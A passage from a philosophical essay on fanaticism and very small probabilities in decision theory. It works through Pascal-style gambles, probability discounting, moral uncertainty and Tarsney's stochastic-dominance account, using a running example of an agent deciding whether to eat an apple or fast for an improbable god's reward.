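| Total with the second option | 10^15 | 10^15 |

If the agent considers only what happens here, the first option is better because it offers a much higher chance of a larger benefit. But the totals are the same as in the devil's sixteenth trade, and the agent chooses the second option because it guarantees 10^15 happy years somewhere.

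Suppose instead that the agent ranks its options the same way whatever happens far away, a principle called separability. Then it must still prefer the first option when it counts the distant galaxy. By the same reasoning, it must accept each of the devil's trades, so if its preferences are transitive, it is reckless.

Russell (2021), in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism*, replies that the general principle can't be right. His proof uses stochastic dominance, which ranks one option above another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of value and more likely to reach some level. He adapts the linked St Petersburg games of Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane. In his version, W is an ordinary St Petersburg game that produces w happy lives, and a separate bonus coin determines the results of X and Y.

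| Bonus coin | W | X | Y | X and Y together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | w | 1 | 2w - 1 | 2w |
| Tails | w | 2w - 1 | 1 | 2w |

X produces 1 life with probability 1/2, 3 with probability 1/4, 7 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each payoff is one life fewer than the corresponding payoff of W, so W is better than X and, for the same reason, better than Y. By separability, running W both here and in a distant galaxy, with the same result in both places, should be better than running X here and Y there. But both arrangements produce 2w lives however the coins land. So separability and stochastic dominance can't both be true if only the number of happy lives matters.

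Russell finds that plausible general principles count against fanaticism, that restricted versions of the same principles support it, and that every consistent view is very strange. He doesn't conclude that fanaticism is false. Under one restriction, separability applies only when the distant events have finitely many possible results. Wilkinson objects that the agent's choice could then still depend on whether Queen Nefertiti once played a St Petersburg game.

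He proposes restricting the principle to distant events that are statistically independent of the agent's options. This excludes Russell's games, which share coins, and the galaxy in the table. But Wilkinson can still derive fanaticism by adding enough independent uncertainty about the rest of the universe. His argument, which uses a theorem by Christian Tarsney, has an awkward consequence for the bounded agent.

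Suppose the agent can either eat an apple or fast for a 10^-20 chance that a god will give 10^30 apples' worth of good, and it is unsure how much good the rest of the universe contains. If this uncertainty is spread over about 10^20 apples or more and has a suitable shape, fasting stochastically dominates eating. The apple affects whether total good reaches a given level only if the universe would otherwise fall short by less than one apple, which is extremely improbable. The god's gift would raise the total past that level from almost anywhere below it.

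An agent whose utility always rises with total good should then fast, even if its utility is bounded. The uncertainty can be realistic, since 10^20 apples do only as much good as saving 10^14 lives, and nobody knows how many inhabited planets there are. So a bound more reliably lets the agent eat lunch if it values its own meals separately from the total good in the universe, as Freeman's hungry person probably does.

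Wilkinson still needs a reason to accept his restricted principle. Savage's sure-thing principle, extended to infinitely many possibilities, would support it, but together with stochastic dominance it conflicts with fanaticism, for much the same reason that Christiano's coin flip causes trouble. Wilkinson therefore looks for a weaker principle, and argues that we should keep as much separability as we can without giving up transitivity or stochastic dominance. That is a reasonable way to repair a theory, but it makes the argument less decisive than it first seemed.

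### Can a little credence in recklessness spread?

Given the arguments on both sides, an agent would be overconfident if it were certain that utility should be bounded. Endoself thought the value of a world probably grows in proportion to its population, and many moral theories imply this. Beckstead and Thomas argue that even a small credence in such a theory can make the agent reckless.

They assume that each theory the agent takes seriously ranks options by expected utility, and that the agent's own preferences do so too. They also assume that the agent goes along with its theories when they agree. If every theory considers one option at least as good as another, and at least one considers it better, the agent prefers it. A theorem by the economist John Harsanyi then implies that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of the theories' utilities:

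u = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + ... + aₙuₙ

Because all the weights are positive, the sum is normally unbounded if any of the theories has unbounded utility, unless the theories cancel each other out.

Suppose the agent gives a weight of almost 1 to a bounded theory that recommends the apple, and a weight of 10^-6 to an unbounded theory. A 10^-20 chance of 10^30 units then contributes 10^-6 × 10^-20 × 10^30 = 10,000 units in favour of fasting. Reducing the unbounded theory's weight to 10^-12 lets the agent eat until the god raises the offer to 10^40 units. The argument doesn't require the weights to equal the agent's credences, and it works however the agent compares the theories' scales.

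Bentham's Bulldog (2025) likewise argues in *Fanaticism Dominates Given Moral Uncertainty* that uncertainty between theories favours the fanatical ones. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* describes where fanaticism could lead in practice. He thinks it would be suspiciously convenient if the chances of infinite value cancelled exactly, so a fanatic would have to keep looking for tiny differences between them. An agent that adopted a limit on utility to avoid this search would have to resume it, because the limit might be a mistake.

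*Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism* (Baker, 2024) examines several possible ways to avoid fanaticism, including normalization, which adjusts the theories' scales before combining them. Under Harsanyi's formula, simple rescaling wouldn't be enough, because multiplying an unbounded utility function by a small positive number leaves it unbounded. The adjustment would have to compress the largest payoffs more than the smaller ones, or give the theory no weight. Either way, the agent would no longer fully respect that theory's ranking of gambles.

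Other solutions don't average the theories. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) compares several rules and finds that one, Highest Median, completely avoids fanaticism. Suppose the agent has 99% credence in a theory on which eating scores 1 and fasting scores 0, and 1% credence in a theory on which eating scores 1 and fasting scores 10^10. The average score is 1 for eating and 10^8 for fasting, so averaging favours fasting. The median, which is the middle score when each is weighted by the agent's credence in its theory, is 1 for eating and 0 for fasting. An agent who follows Highest Median therefore eats, however much the god offers.

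The paper also considers a trimmed average, which partly avoids the problem by discarding extreme scores. Choosing the option with the best worst-case score doesn't avoid it, because an unlikely theory can decide the choice by giving an option a very low score. But the paper does allow unlikely theories to matter sometimes. If the more credible theories rate two options equally, it seems reasonable to let a less credible theory break the tie.

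Beckstead and Thomas mention two other responses. Some philosophers deny that there are interesting rules for how preferences should reflect uncertainty about value. Others recommend following whichever theory the agent finds most credible. An agent that follows this advice can eat lunch if it has 51% credence in a bounded theory and 49% in a reckless one. If a good argument for recklessness then reverses those credences, the agent should skip lunch.

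## May the agent ignore very small probabilities?

Even an agent that limits its own utility can become reckless if it gives a little weight to a reckless moral theory. Some philosophers therefore leave the utilities and credences alone and change the rule that combines them. The oldest such proposal dates from 1714, when Nicolaus Bernoulli, who had posed the St Petersburg problem, suggested that people should treat very small probabilities as zero. Bradley Monton revived the idea in 2019 under the name Nicolausian discounting, in which the agent rounds every small enough probability down to zero and then maximises expected utility as usual. Monton argued that people who never do this would needlessly end up poor or close to death in cases like the St Petersburg game and Pascal's mugging.

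Suppose the agent ignores anything with a probability below 0.00001. It then ignores a god to whom it gives a probability of 10^-20, whatever he offers, and eats the apple. The St Petersburg game is worth sixteen apples to the agent, because a first head on flip 17 has a probability of about 0.000008, and a first head on any later flip is even less likely.

The agent also stays open to evidence, unlike one that gives the god zero credence. It rounds the probability only when it makes a decision, so its credence is still 10^-20 and can rise. If the voice from the sky correctly predicts fifty coin flips, the credence rises above 0.00001 and the agent starts to take the god into account.

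The fiftieth correct prediction, however, raises the value to the agent of his offer of 10^30 units from nothing to about 10^25. The same jump occurs whenever a probability rises above the threshold, so a payoff with a probability of 0.000011 can still outweigh any sure good if the payoff is large enough.

The devil's trades show how little protection this gives. A dying person who follows the discounting rule accepts 11,507 of them and refuses the next one, because it would take the probability of surviving below the threshold. By then, the person has swapped a sure year of life for a 99.999% chance of dying that night. A lower threshold would make things worse, because the person would accept more trades.

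### Seat belts

A higher threshold would stop the trades sooner, but the agent would then ignore dangers that people sensibly guard against. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested a threshold of one in ten thousand. That was roughly the chance that a man of fifty-six would die within a day, which such a man doesn't usually worry about. But the chance of a fatal crash on a single car journey is much lower than that, and people still wear seat belts.

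Suppose a seat belt has a one-in-ten-million chance of saving the agent's life on any given trip. If a life is worth a million apples, fastening the belt is worth a tenth of an apple, which is enough to justify two seconds of effort. But at either threshold, the agent treats the danger as zero and never fastens the belt. Over 50,000 trips, it runs a 0.5% risk of dying because it wasn't wearing one.

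A proposal on LessWrong ties the threshold to how many such gambles a person will face in a lifetime, on the grounds that expected utility is a good guide when wins and losses have a chance to average out. Someone who turns down a god with a credence of 10^-20 at every lunch for eighty years has about a 3 × 10^-16 chance of ever missing a reward, even if the god's existence is an independent chance at each lunch. With a lifetime threshold of one in a thousand, the agent could ignore the god and would still have reason to wear a seat belt.

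Averaging is an old argument for expected utility itself. Tarsney (2018) explains in *Exceeding Expectations* that, over an endless series of independent gambles, the law of large numbers guarantees that maximising expected utility almost certainly does better than any given alternative rule. He reports a general consensus that arguments of this kind fail, partly because nobody faces an endless series. The LessWrong proposal takes this limit into account by using expected utility only where a life is long enough for the averaging to work.

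But it has trouble with people who don't drive much. Someone with only 1,000 trips left has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of ever needing the belt, which is below the lifetime threshold, so this person should leave it undone. Yet the belt does as much for them on today's trip as it does for a taxi driver. The agent could count seat belts together with smoke alarms, vaccinations and every other precaution, which would bring the total above the threshold. But it would then need a reason not to count the god of fasting together with every other unlikely god, since there may be enough of them to pass the threshold too.

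### Everything is improbable

Whether an outcome counts as improbable also depends on how finely one describes it. Suppose a lottery has a million equally likely tickets, each with a different prize between 100 and 200 apples. Each prize has a probability of 0.000001, so an agent that ignores probabilities below 0.00001 ignores every prize and values the lottery at zero. It would rather have one apple, even though every ticket wins at least 100. This violates statewise dominance, the principle that an agent shouldn't choose an option that turns out worse than another whatever happens.

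The results of eating lunch can be divided in the same way. "The apple tastes good" is very likely, but "the apple tastes good and the agent finishes it 74.31862 seconds after the first bite" is very unlikely. If an agent that ignores very small probabilities described every result of eating in this much detail, it would ignore them all.

Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, lists further problems with excluding improbable states. The agent becomes indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one, so it wouldn't cross the room to swap an apple with a one-in-a-million chance of being poisoned for one with a one-in-a-billion chance. It is also indifferent between a small risk of a stomach ache and an equally small risk of death. It won't take any bet on an excluded state, however generous the odds. Presumably it would also take the other side of that bet on any terms,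 promising to hand over everything it owns if the state occurs in return for a penny.

Ignored risks can add up as well. Suppose someone offers the agent a slice of apple worth a thousandth of a whole one, with a 0.000009 chance that the slice contains a fatal poison. The agent ignores the poison and eats the slice, and does the same whenever it is offered another on the same terms. After 1,000 slices it has had the equivalent of one apple and run nearly a 1% risk of death, and after a million it is almost certainly dead.

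Yoaav Isaacs raised an objection of this sort in 2016 against Nicholas Smith, who had defended ignoring small probabilities two years earlier. Isaacs argued that Smith's proposal permits people to take arbitrarily high risks for arbitrarily small rewards, unless Smith gives up dominance reasoning. Smith replied by questioning whether decision theory has to make sense of infinite decisions, and he denied that the implication was so undesirable.

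The part of Smith's reply about infinity doesn't help here, because the slices don't involve anything infinite. The agent can do better by treating the million slices as a single choice and rejecting it. This is sensible, but the agent needs to know which choices belong together. Someone who eats an apple a day may eat 29,000 in a lifetime without ever choosing to eat that many.

### Cutting off the tails

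Tail discounting solves the problem with fine descriptions. The agent arranges an option's outcomes from worst to best, cuts off a small share of probability at each end, and calculates the expected utility of what is left, instead of ignoring individual outcomes. In the lottery with a million tickets, the agent drops the ten smallest prizes and the ten largest and values the rest at about 150 apples. Describing the prizes more finely makes no difference, because similar prizes are next to each other in the order.

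Tail discounting still ignores some improvements. If the agent has a credence of 10^-20 in a god who would give 10^30 units to anyone who eats the apple, and who would take nothing from anybody, then eating is better with this possibility than without it, but the agent treats the two cases as equal. It could use dominance to break such ties, so this objection isn't very serious.

In *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, Cibinel (2023) raises a harder problem. In gambles like the lottery, every outcome is improbable but none should be ignored, so anyone who discounts small probabilities needs a procedure to tell these harmless cases from the problematic ones. Cibinel argues that every precise procedure either gives fanatical verdicts or leads to cyclic preferences, in which the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

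It isn't hard to see how tail discounting could bring the fanaticism back. Suppose the agent has a ticket with exactly a 0.00001 chance of winning 10^50 units. The whole prize lies in the part that the agent cuts off, so it values the ticket at zero. Now a stranger offers to raise the chance by 10^-30 in return for the agent's lunch. The extra 10^-30 sticks out beyond the cut, and the agent counts it in full:

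10^-30 × 10^50 = 10^20 units

So the agent gives up lunch for a change in probability ten billion times smaller than its credence in the god. It would do so for any change, however tiny, if the prize were large enough.

The agent could avoid this by letting the threshold depend on the choice at hand. For example, it might compare two options directly and ignore any difference in probability below 0.00001. It would then ignore the extra 10^-30. But its preferences among slices of apple would form a cycle. The agent prefers one slice to none, two slices to one, and so on up to 1,000, because it ignores the small risk that each slice adds. When it compares 1,000 slices with none, however, the risk of death is nearly 1%. That is an expected loss of about 9,000 apples, against a gain of one apple's worth of food, so it prefers none. According to Cibinel, other attempts to let the threshold vary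 with context run into the same problem.

Beckstead and Thomas also consider a refined version of the discounting view, and their trilemma applies to it, so Cibinel's result shouldn't be very surprising. It adds that a discounter can't count on escaping fanaticism even by accepting timidity. A discounter could accept the cycles instead, but would then risk paying the devil for a series of trades that leads back to where they started.

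### Paying to change one's mind

Kosonen has argued that a clever trader can take apples from an agent who ignores very small probabilities, even if the agent's preferences don't form a cycle. In Kosonen's argument, the trader exploits the agent's violation of Independence, the axiom that mixing two options with the same chance of something else shouldn't reverse a preference between them.

Suppose the agent's threshold is again 0.00001 and it has a ticket that becomes valid only if a fair coin lands heads. A valid ticket has a 0.000015 chance of winning 10^30 units. Before the flip, the agent's chance of winning is 0.0000075, which it treats as zero. So it will give up a bite of its apple to swap the ticket for a voucher that gives it another apple on heads. If the coin lands heads, the ticket's chance of winning is above the threshold, and the ticket is now worth far more to the agent than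 another apple, so it gives up a second bite to swap back. If the coin lands tails, both the ticket and the voucher are worthless. Either way, the agent ends up with what it would have had if it had kept the ticket, minus one or two bites.

An agent that sees this coming can refuse the first swap, knowing that it would later undo the swap, or commit to keeping the voucher. Kosonen considers various ways to avoid exploitation and concludes that the argument still undermines discounting. That may be right, but it gives little reason to return to unbounded expected utility, because an agent that maximizes it can also foresee that it will give up an apple to exchange one St Petersburg ticket for another.

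### Dominance as the whole theory

The discounting rule fails partly because it discards information. Tarsney's alternative keeps all the probabilities, however small, but demands much less of the agent. Tarsney proposes that rationality requires only that the agent not choose a stochastically dominated option, in the same sense of dominance that Russell uses.

His example is a pair of tickets on a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 on heads and nothing on tails, and the Tails ticket pays $2 on tails and nothing on heads. Both tickets have the same chance of paying at least $1, and only the Tails ticket can pay $2, so the Tails ticket dominates even though it does worse if the coin lands heads. Almost everyone agrees that people shouldn't choose the Heads ticket, because the Tails ticket is at least as likely to pay any given sum or more.

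Tarsney's claim that nothing else is required is much more controversial. Here is how it applies to lunch and the god with a credence of 10^-20:

| | Chance of at least 1 unit | Chance of at least 10^30 units |
|---|---|---|
| Eat the apple | 1 | 0 |
| Fast | 10^-20 | 10^-20 |

Eating is more likely to bring at least one unit, and fasting is more likely to bring 10^30 units, so neither dominates the other. The agent may therefore eat or fast, whatever the god offers, even eternal bliss. Suppose fasting has a 2 × 10^-20 chance of bliss, while eating has half that chance but also provides an apple. An agent who puts infinite value first has to fast, but Tarsney's rule permits both.

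So far this looks too lenient. It lets a rescuer who cares only about saving lives choose a 51% chance of saving ten people over a 50% chance of saving a thousand, because the smaller rescue is slightly more likely to save somebody. Tarsney thinks a complete theory of choice should forbid this. Ordinary decision theory forbids it only if we add a claim about how utility increases with the number of lives saved. Without that claim, an agent who is averse enough to risk can satisfy all the usual axioms and still choose the smaller rescue.

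### What the agent doesn't know about everything else

Tarsney's solution is to include everything that the agent's choice doesn't affect. A young person choosing a pension fund cares about their total wealth at retirement, and most of that may depend on their house, their job and their other savings. In the same way, someone who cares about the total amount of good in the world is very uncertain how much there will be, whatever they do. Tarsney calls this background uncertainty. It can make one option dominate another, even though it is the same for every option.

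To see how, suppose the agent can have one apple for sure or a chance p of V apples' worth of good. As in Wilkinson's argument about the god, an option lifts the total past a given level only if the rest of the world falls short of that level by no more than the option adds. The long shot also has to pay off, so it is at least as likely to reach every level when, for every level:

p × P(shortfall of V or less) ≥ P(shortfall of 1 or less)

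If the agent's uncertainty is spread out widely, a shortfall of V or less is nearly V times as likely as a shortfall of one or less, provided V isn't too large. The condition is then roughly p × V ≥ 1, which amounts to comparing expected utilities. But the probability of a shortfall can't exceed 1, so once V is larger than the whole range of the agent's uncertainty, increasing it further has almost no effect, and the condition can be met only if p is large enough.

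The exact numbers depend on the shape of the uncertainty. A convenient shape is the Laplace distribution, which has a peak in the middle and falls off by the same proportion with each further step outwards. If the average distance from the peak is r apples, the long shot dominates when p is greater than (1 - e^(-1/r)) / (1 - e^(-V/r)). With r set at a billion apples, this gives:

| Prize, in apples | Probability that makes expected utilities equal | Probability needed for the long shot to dominate |
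|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10^-3 | Very slightly more than 10^-3 |
| 10^6 | 10^-6 | 1.0005 × 10^-6 |
| 10^9 | 10^-9 | 1.6 × 10^-9 |
| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 10^-9 |
| 10^30 | 10^-30 | 10^-9 |

Dominance and expected utility have practically the same implications in the first two rows but differ in the last two. With this much background uncertainty, dominance does not require the agent to accept a chance below about one in a billion, however large the prize, so the agent may ignore the god and eat.

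A little uncertainty is enough to settle ordinary choices. If the average distance from the peak is only three lives, a 50% chance of saving a thousand people dominates a 51% chance of saving ten.

These calculations illustrate two general results that Tarsney proves. If one option has higher expected value than another, it dominates given enough background uncertainty of the right kind. But when its advantage depends on tiny probabilities of astronomical payoffs, it needs far more uncertainty to dominate. *Layman's summary of resolving pascallian decision problems*, a forum post about his paper, describes the paradox in the first result, that the gamble can be better across the board than the supposed guarantee. A commenter on the post stressed the second result, that in extreme enough cases neither option dominates and either is permissible.

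This gives discounters the threshold they wanted, but unlike their view, it doesn't make a chance just below the threshold worthless. The agent may take that chance, and it must take any chance above the threshold.

### The conditions

Tarsney's results require the agent's uncertainty to have what he calls large tails, meaning that the proportion by which the probabilities fall with each step outward is limited. The Laplace distribution meets this condition, but the ordinary bell curve doesn't. Far out on the low side of a bell curve, the probabilities fall so steeply that if the world falls short of a given level, it almost certainly does so by less than one apple. A sure apple would make up that shortfall, but a gamble that probably yields nothing probably wouldn't. So if the agent's uncertainty follows a bell curve, no gamble that might yield nothing dominates a sure apple, however wide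 the curve. *Thresholds for Pascal's Mugging*, a forum post that considers several answers to the mugger, also notes that this answer depends on the shape of the uncertainty.

The background must also be independent of the choice and its outcome, which may often not be the case. For instance, nobody knows exactly which animals are conscious, and the answer affects both how much good there is in the rest of the world and how much good a donation to animal welfare would do. If such uncertainties are widespread, much of our uncertainty about the rest of the world isn't background in Tarsney's sense.

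Where these conditions hold, the threshold is roughly one divided by the spread of the uncertainty, measured in units of the sure good. Tarsney quotes a calculation by Bostrom on which a tiny reduction in the risk of human extinction outweighs saving a billion lives, because the future could contain 10^52 lives. On Tarsney's reading, the calculation implies that people should pass up enormous good today even if their chance of affecting the future at all were around 10^-30. On Tarsney's own account, someone who could save one life for sure would have to prefer such a chance only if their uncertainty about the rest of the world were spread over roughly 10^30 lives or more.

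Wilkinson's argument required the agent to fast at a credence of 10^-20 if its uncertainty was spread over about 10^20 apples and had a suitable shape. Such a shape is hard to get, because the long shot can dominate only if its probability is at least as high as the probability that the background falls within any particular one-apple interval. The agent therefore has to spread nearly all of its credence thinly.

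Suppose the agent has a 1% credence that humans are alone in the universe and won't last much longer than they already have. About 100 billion people have ever lived, so if each life is worth up to a million apples, the total value in that case lies within a range of about 10^17 apples. Some one-apple interval in that range then has a probability of at least 10^-19, which is ten times the agent's credence in the god. So fasting doesn't dominate, and the agent may eat, even if it thinks that the universe is probably enormous.

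That supports eating lunch, but it also means the threshold behaves strangely. If astronomers found life on a million planets, the agent would lose most of its credence in a small universe, the threshold would fall, and the agent might have to skip a meal it was free to eat the day before. Tarsney admits that it seems implausible for background uncertainty to affect what people are required to do, and he defends the conclusion at some length. It is less strange than the Egyptology problem for bounded utility, because learning about distant planets changes only which options the agent must reject and never requires it to do something worse at every level of value.

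### Is permission enough?

Sempere (2022), in *Infinite Ethics 101*, calls it absurd to make dominance the whole theory of choice, and suspects that academic incentives favour startling claims over modest ones. He would keep expected value and use dominance as a backup where expected values fail. This works well in some infinite cases, such as ranking the Petrograd game above the St Petersburg game, which it dominates even though both have infinite expected utility. But the backup doesn't apply to a god who offers a finite 10^30 units, because that offer has a usable expected value, so Sempere's agent would still skip lunch.

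The published version of Tarsney's argument is also more modest than the earlier one. It uses background uncertainty to justify maximising expected value in ordinary cases and departing from it in extreme ones. This is compatible with maximising a utility function that always increases with moral value but not in direct proportion to it, and that could have an upper limit. An agent that maximises such a function never chooses a dominated option, so it makes the sensible choice in ordinary rescues however cautious it is.

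In *Against Anti-fanaticism* (2024), Tarsney gives a different reason to think that the agent is permitted, but not required, to ignore the long shot. He argues that anyone who insists on always preferring the sure good must reject at least one of three very plausible principles: that preferences shouldn't form cycles, that agents should respect a minimal form of dominance, and that any outcome could be better or worse. The arguments for requiring the long shot rest on more contentious premises. So people who dislike fanaticism should allow preferences to be incomplete, which means that an agent may have no preference between the apple and the gamble without being indifferent between them.

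A well-known weakness of incomplete preferences is that an agent can make a series of permissible choices and end up worse off. The agent may swap its apple for the god's offer, since neither dominates the other, and then swap the offer for half an apple for the same reason. To avoid ending up with half an apple instead of a whole one, the agent has to remember what it gave up, or choose a plan for the whole afternoon and stick to it. This seems a small burden for one lunch, but it might become a large one over a lifetime.

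### Lunch for one

All this assumes that the agent cares about the total amount of good in the world. Tarsney claims only that background uncertainty is unavoidable for people who give that total at least some weight. Freeman's hungry person was thinking about an apple and a rumbling stomach, and may give no weight to the total good in the world.

For someone who cares only about their own life, the background is how well the rest of that life will go. This is uncertain, but over a range of perhaps a million apples, far less than 10^20. The range may also have a lower limit, since there is presumably some worst way for a life to go. If so, no gamble that might yield nothing can dominate a sure apple, because only eating guarantees a total at least one apple above the worst. The hungry person may therefore eat, whatever a god offers for fasting, unless he is certain to deliver it.

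The reasoning that lets a purely selfish agent ignore remote possibilities involving gods also permits it to take one apple instead of a 99% chance of a thousand good lunches. The rule still requires the agent to prefer two apples to one, but it offers little other useful advice.

Very few people care only about themselves. Suppose the agent values a stranger's good a millionth as much as its own, and its uncertainty about the world is spread over 10^20 apples in the way that Tarsney needs. That is a spread of 10^14 in terms of its own meals. The agent now has to accept the 99% chance of a thousand lunches, and it has to accept long shots down to a probability of about 10^-14 if the prize is big enough. Below that, it may accept or refuse. It can therefore refuse any offer from a god with a credence of 10^-20, however large, because that probability is a million times too small.

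This comes closer to what Freeman asked for than any threshold chosen by hand. If the agent knows that the god is improbable enough, it can ignore how much the god promises and decide whether to eat based on its hunger. But the rule would also permit it to skip every meal for the same god, and nothing in the theory makes hunger a better reason than the god's promise.
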